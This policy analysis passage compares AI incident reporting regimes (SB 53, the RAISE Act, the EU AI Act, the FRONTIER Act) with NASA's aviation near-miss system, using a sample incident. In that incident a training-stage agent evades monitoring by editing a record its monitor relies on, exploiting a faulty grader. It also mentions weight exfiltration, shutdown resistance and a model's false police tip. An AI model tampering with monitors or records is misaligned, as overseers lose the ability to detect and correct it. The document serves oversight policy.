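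The sample incident is more clearly deceptive than catastrophic. The agent plainly subverted monitoring by altering a record that the lab's monitor relied on. But it did so in a software-repair exercise, and the lab could reasonably conclude that nothing about the incident pointed to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The lab would then have no duty to report it.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It defines these as incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds deadlines and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including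 a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the lab. Neither the Act nor the Code would require a provider to report a falsified log that harmed nobody.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | The same definition | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
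| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public-records law | Appears to follow California's rule | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Return to other labs | An annual summary, anonymized and aggregated, to state leaders | An annual public report | No duty to return lessons |

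A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. Hoefer cites a case in which one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. If the incident had qualified under SB 53, Anthropic could have reported it more than two months after it happened and still met the 15-day limit.

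The reports would also contain little detail. California's law requires them to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The lab in the sample report could meet these requirements without mentioning the faulty grader. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to ask follow-up questions and to specify what a report must contain.

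Critics also object that the laws restrict what states may do with developers' confidential assessments of the risks of internal use. California's agency may send incident reports to the federal government, and the EU AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements. California's first annual summary is due from January 1, 2027, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or a developer's cybersecurity. There may be only a handful of reports in a year, so a summary that avoids identifying anyone will explain very little about the incidents.

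### Freedom-of-information requests

Anyone, including journalists, rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers, can request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use by removing the requirement to show that disclosure would substantially harm a company's competitive position. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

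The costs, scores, launch date and customers' names in the sample report would almost certainly qualify. The description of what the agent did is less certain to. In a 2023 case about suppliers of execution drugs, a federal appeals court held that information is not "commercial" merely because disclosing it might have commercial consequences for the company. A lab could still argue that the description is itself commercial because it concerns the lab's product. But if the lab's real worry is embarrassment or a lawsuit, Exemption 4 protects the description poorly.

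Congress can remove this doubt by passing a statute that specifically exempts a class of reports from disclosure. FOIA's Exemption 3 recognizes such statutes, but not an agency's promise alone. CISA 2015 exempts cyber threat indicators that companies share with the government, and provides that sharing them does not waive trade-secret protection. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 goes further and keeps a company's incident report out of evidence in court, though a plaintiff can still sue over the incident and obtain the underlying records.

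That approach addresses Hoefer's concern that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as an engineer. A FOIA exemption alone would not address it, because a court could still order the lab to produce its own copy.

### How NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

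The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a program for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to use it because the FAA also enforces the rules and can suspend their licenses. NASA, which has expertise in aviation but no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. The FAA still pays for most of the system, and NASA runs it with a contractor's staff. It now receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

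The report form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may call the reporter with questions. If they find an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can correct it. They then cut off the strip and return it to the reporter, keeping no copy. They also remove or generalize names, dates, airlines and anything else that could identify the people involved. The edited report can then enter a public database, and NASA publishes selected lessons in a monthly newsletter.

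A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record that she broke the rule. NASA returns a strip from the report form, which she can use to prove that she reported. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or a pilot who lacks the competence to fly, and she loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. A regulation also bars the FAA from using the reports themselves for enforcement, except reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names included.

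Two features would suit a system for AI incidents particularly well. The body that collects reports cannot punish the people who file them, and its analysts can ask questions before deleting a reporter's details. An analyst who called the lab in the sample report could find out exactly what the grader had failed to compare, then write a warning that included this fact but no trade secrets.

### Why the aviation model fits a handful of labs poorly

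The NASA system protects individual pilots. There are many thousands of them, so removing a pilot's name and airline leaves almost no way to identify her. A frontier lab, by contrast, is a company with only a few peers, all of which follow its plans closely.

Suppose the clearinghouse warns six labs about an incident involving a coding agent near the end of training. An engineer at one lab knows the incident did not happen there, which leaves five. If only two of those are expected to launch a coding model soon, two candidates remain. When one of them postpones its launch a few weeks later, she can be fairly sure that the incident happened at that lab. The clearinghouse never disclosed the lab's name or launch date, but its warning helped her explain the delay.

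If a clearinghouse waited to share a fault until three labs had reported it, it would hide each lab's identity, but two more labs would have to repeat the failure before the clearinghouse warned anyone about the first.

A clearinghouse could do better by asking labs to check for a weakness without describing the incident that exposed it. It could ask every lab, including the one that reported the incident, to confirm that no automated monitor relies on a record the agent can edit. This would reveal nothing about who failed, when, or with which model, and the answers would show how common the weakness is. The approach works well when the cause can be stated as a general rule, but badly for an unusual failure that engineers can understand only by studying the transcripts, or for one that involves a method only one lab uses.

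The immunity is also hard to copy. A pilot fears losing her license, and the FAA can promise not to take it. A lab has to worry about the FTC, state attorneys general, customers and rivals, and no agency can make a promise on behalf of all of them. The FAA's program for companies is a closer parallel. An airline that promptly discloses and corrects its own violation can avoid a civil penalty. Since 1996, a federal statute has also let the FAA withhold safety information that companies submit voluntarily, if disclosure would discourage them from submitting it. Neither measure blocks private lawsuits, yet airlines continue to report. Labs might therefore accept incomplete protection, especially if the clearinghouse had a record of keeping its promises.

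### The federal reporting bills

Several proposals in Congress would send incident reports to the federal government. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. It grew out of a broader discussion draft from June that would have sent accident reports to CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill would instead create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports, write the rules and license the organizations that audit the largest developers, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The same office would therefore collect reports and act as regulator, a combination that the aviation system abandoned in 1976.

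Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would cover a wider range of incidents. His announcement, published in the Gladewater Mirror as *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, lists models that attempt to evade human oversight or resist shutdown among the reportable incidents. Developers of designated models would have seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Department, which would have to inform congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours. The agent in the sample report evaded oversight, so the bill would probably cover that incident. The announcement mentions sharing reports with intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, but not sharing lessons with other labs.

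Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third proposal in September. According to Asianet Newsable, it would require safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing and oversight. The outlet's account mentions no clearinghouse. OpenAI supported the Obernolte–Trahan framework and was open to the senators' plan.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. The House does not appear to have voted on the FRONTIER Act by December 5, and the bill will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes it first. Lau and colleagues wrote on December 1 that it was still unclear what AI legislation would look like under the incoming Democratic majorities.

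### The sample report under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act covers the same four kinds of incident as the state laws, but developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if it caused no injury. As in the state laws, they would have to report deception only if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The lab could argue that its agent's tampering did not meet this condition, and that the lab had not lost control because it could stop the agent at any time. It might also argue that a model still in training was not yet "made available or used" in commerce, as the bill's definition requires, although the bill elsewhere explicitly covers internal use. The report might therefore never reach the government as a critical safety incident, but it could still influence the summary of risks from internal use that large developers would have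 to submit, normally every three months.

Suppose the lab decides that the incident qualifies, because a more capable agent with the same behavior could hide a serious attack. It must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident occurred. The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, and the lab may not yet know that its grader was at fault. Sensibly, the bill lets developers amend their reports. The table shows what the lab would have to submit and what information could come out of the process.

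| Field | What goes in | What could come out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the model did | A description, with the reason it qualifies | A count of incidents involving deception |
| 2. Model and training stage | Whether the incident involved internal use | A count of incidents in internal use |
| 3. Capability scores | Only if they help to explain the risk | Nothing |
| 4. Task, environment and vendor | Nothing, unless regulations require it | Nothing |
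| 5. Suspected cause in training | Nothing, unless regulations require it | At most a broad category |
| 6. How it was caught | Nothing, unless regulations require it | Probably nothing |
| 7. Which safeguard failed | Probably a brief mention | Probably nothing |
| 8. The fix and its cost | Nothing, unless regulations require it | Nothing |
| 9. Effect on the release date | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10. Customers affected | Nothing, unless regulations require it | Nothing |

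The bill provides for an annual report to Congress and the President, starting by January 1, 2028, with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents the Under Secretary has reviewed. The report would exclude anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, cybersecurity or "risk-prevention mechanisms." A monitor is a risk-prevention mechanism, so a cautious official would omit how it failed, at least until the lab had repaired it. The tampering might appear only in a sentence saying that developers reported four incidents, including one in which a model deceived its developer. If the lab reported the incident in February, the annual report would be due the following January, and the bill does not require anyone to send it to other labs.

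Very little of this creates antitrust risk, because almost nothing reaches a competitor. The confidentiality protection has gaps, however. Only officials who need the information may see a report, but state attorneys general can opt in to receive the reports. They can also sue developers that break the reporting rules for up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. PolicyRisk describes the bill's FOIA exemption as covering auditors' assessment reports and their supporting materials. If the exemption does not extend to incident reports, those reports will depend on Exemption 4, which may not protect embarrassing facts that are not commercial. The section that creates the reporting duty also does not bar using a report against the lab that filed it.

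The Under Secretary could correct part of this without new legislation. The bill allows regulations to require additional information, which could include the suspected cause, the detection method and the failed safeguard. Sending warnings to labs would be harder, because the bill requires the Under Secretary to limit access to reports to personnel who need them and provides only for the annual summary. Arnold and Llerena recommend expressly authorizing the government to pass information to vulnerable companies. Within days of receiving the sample report, the Under Secretary could then send every lab a one-line check on its monitors without revealing whose agent had tampered with its log.
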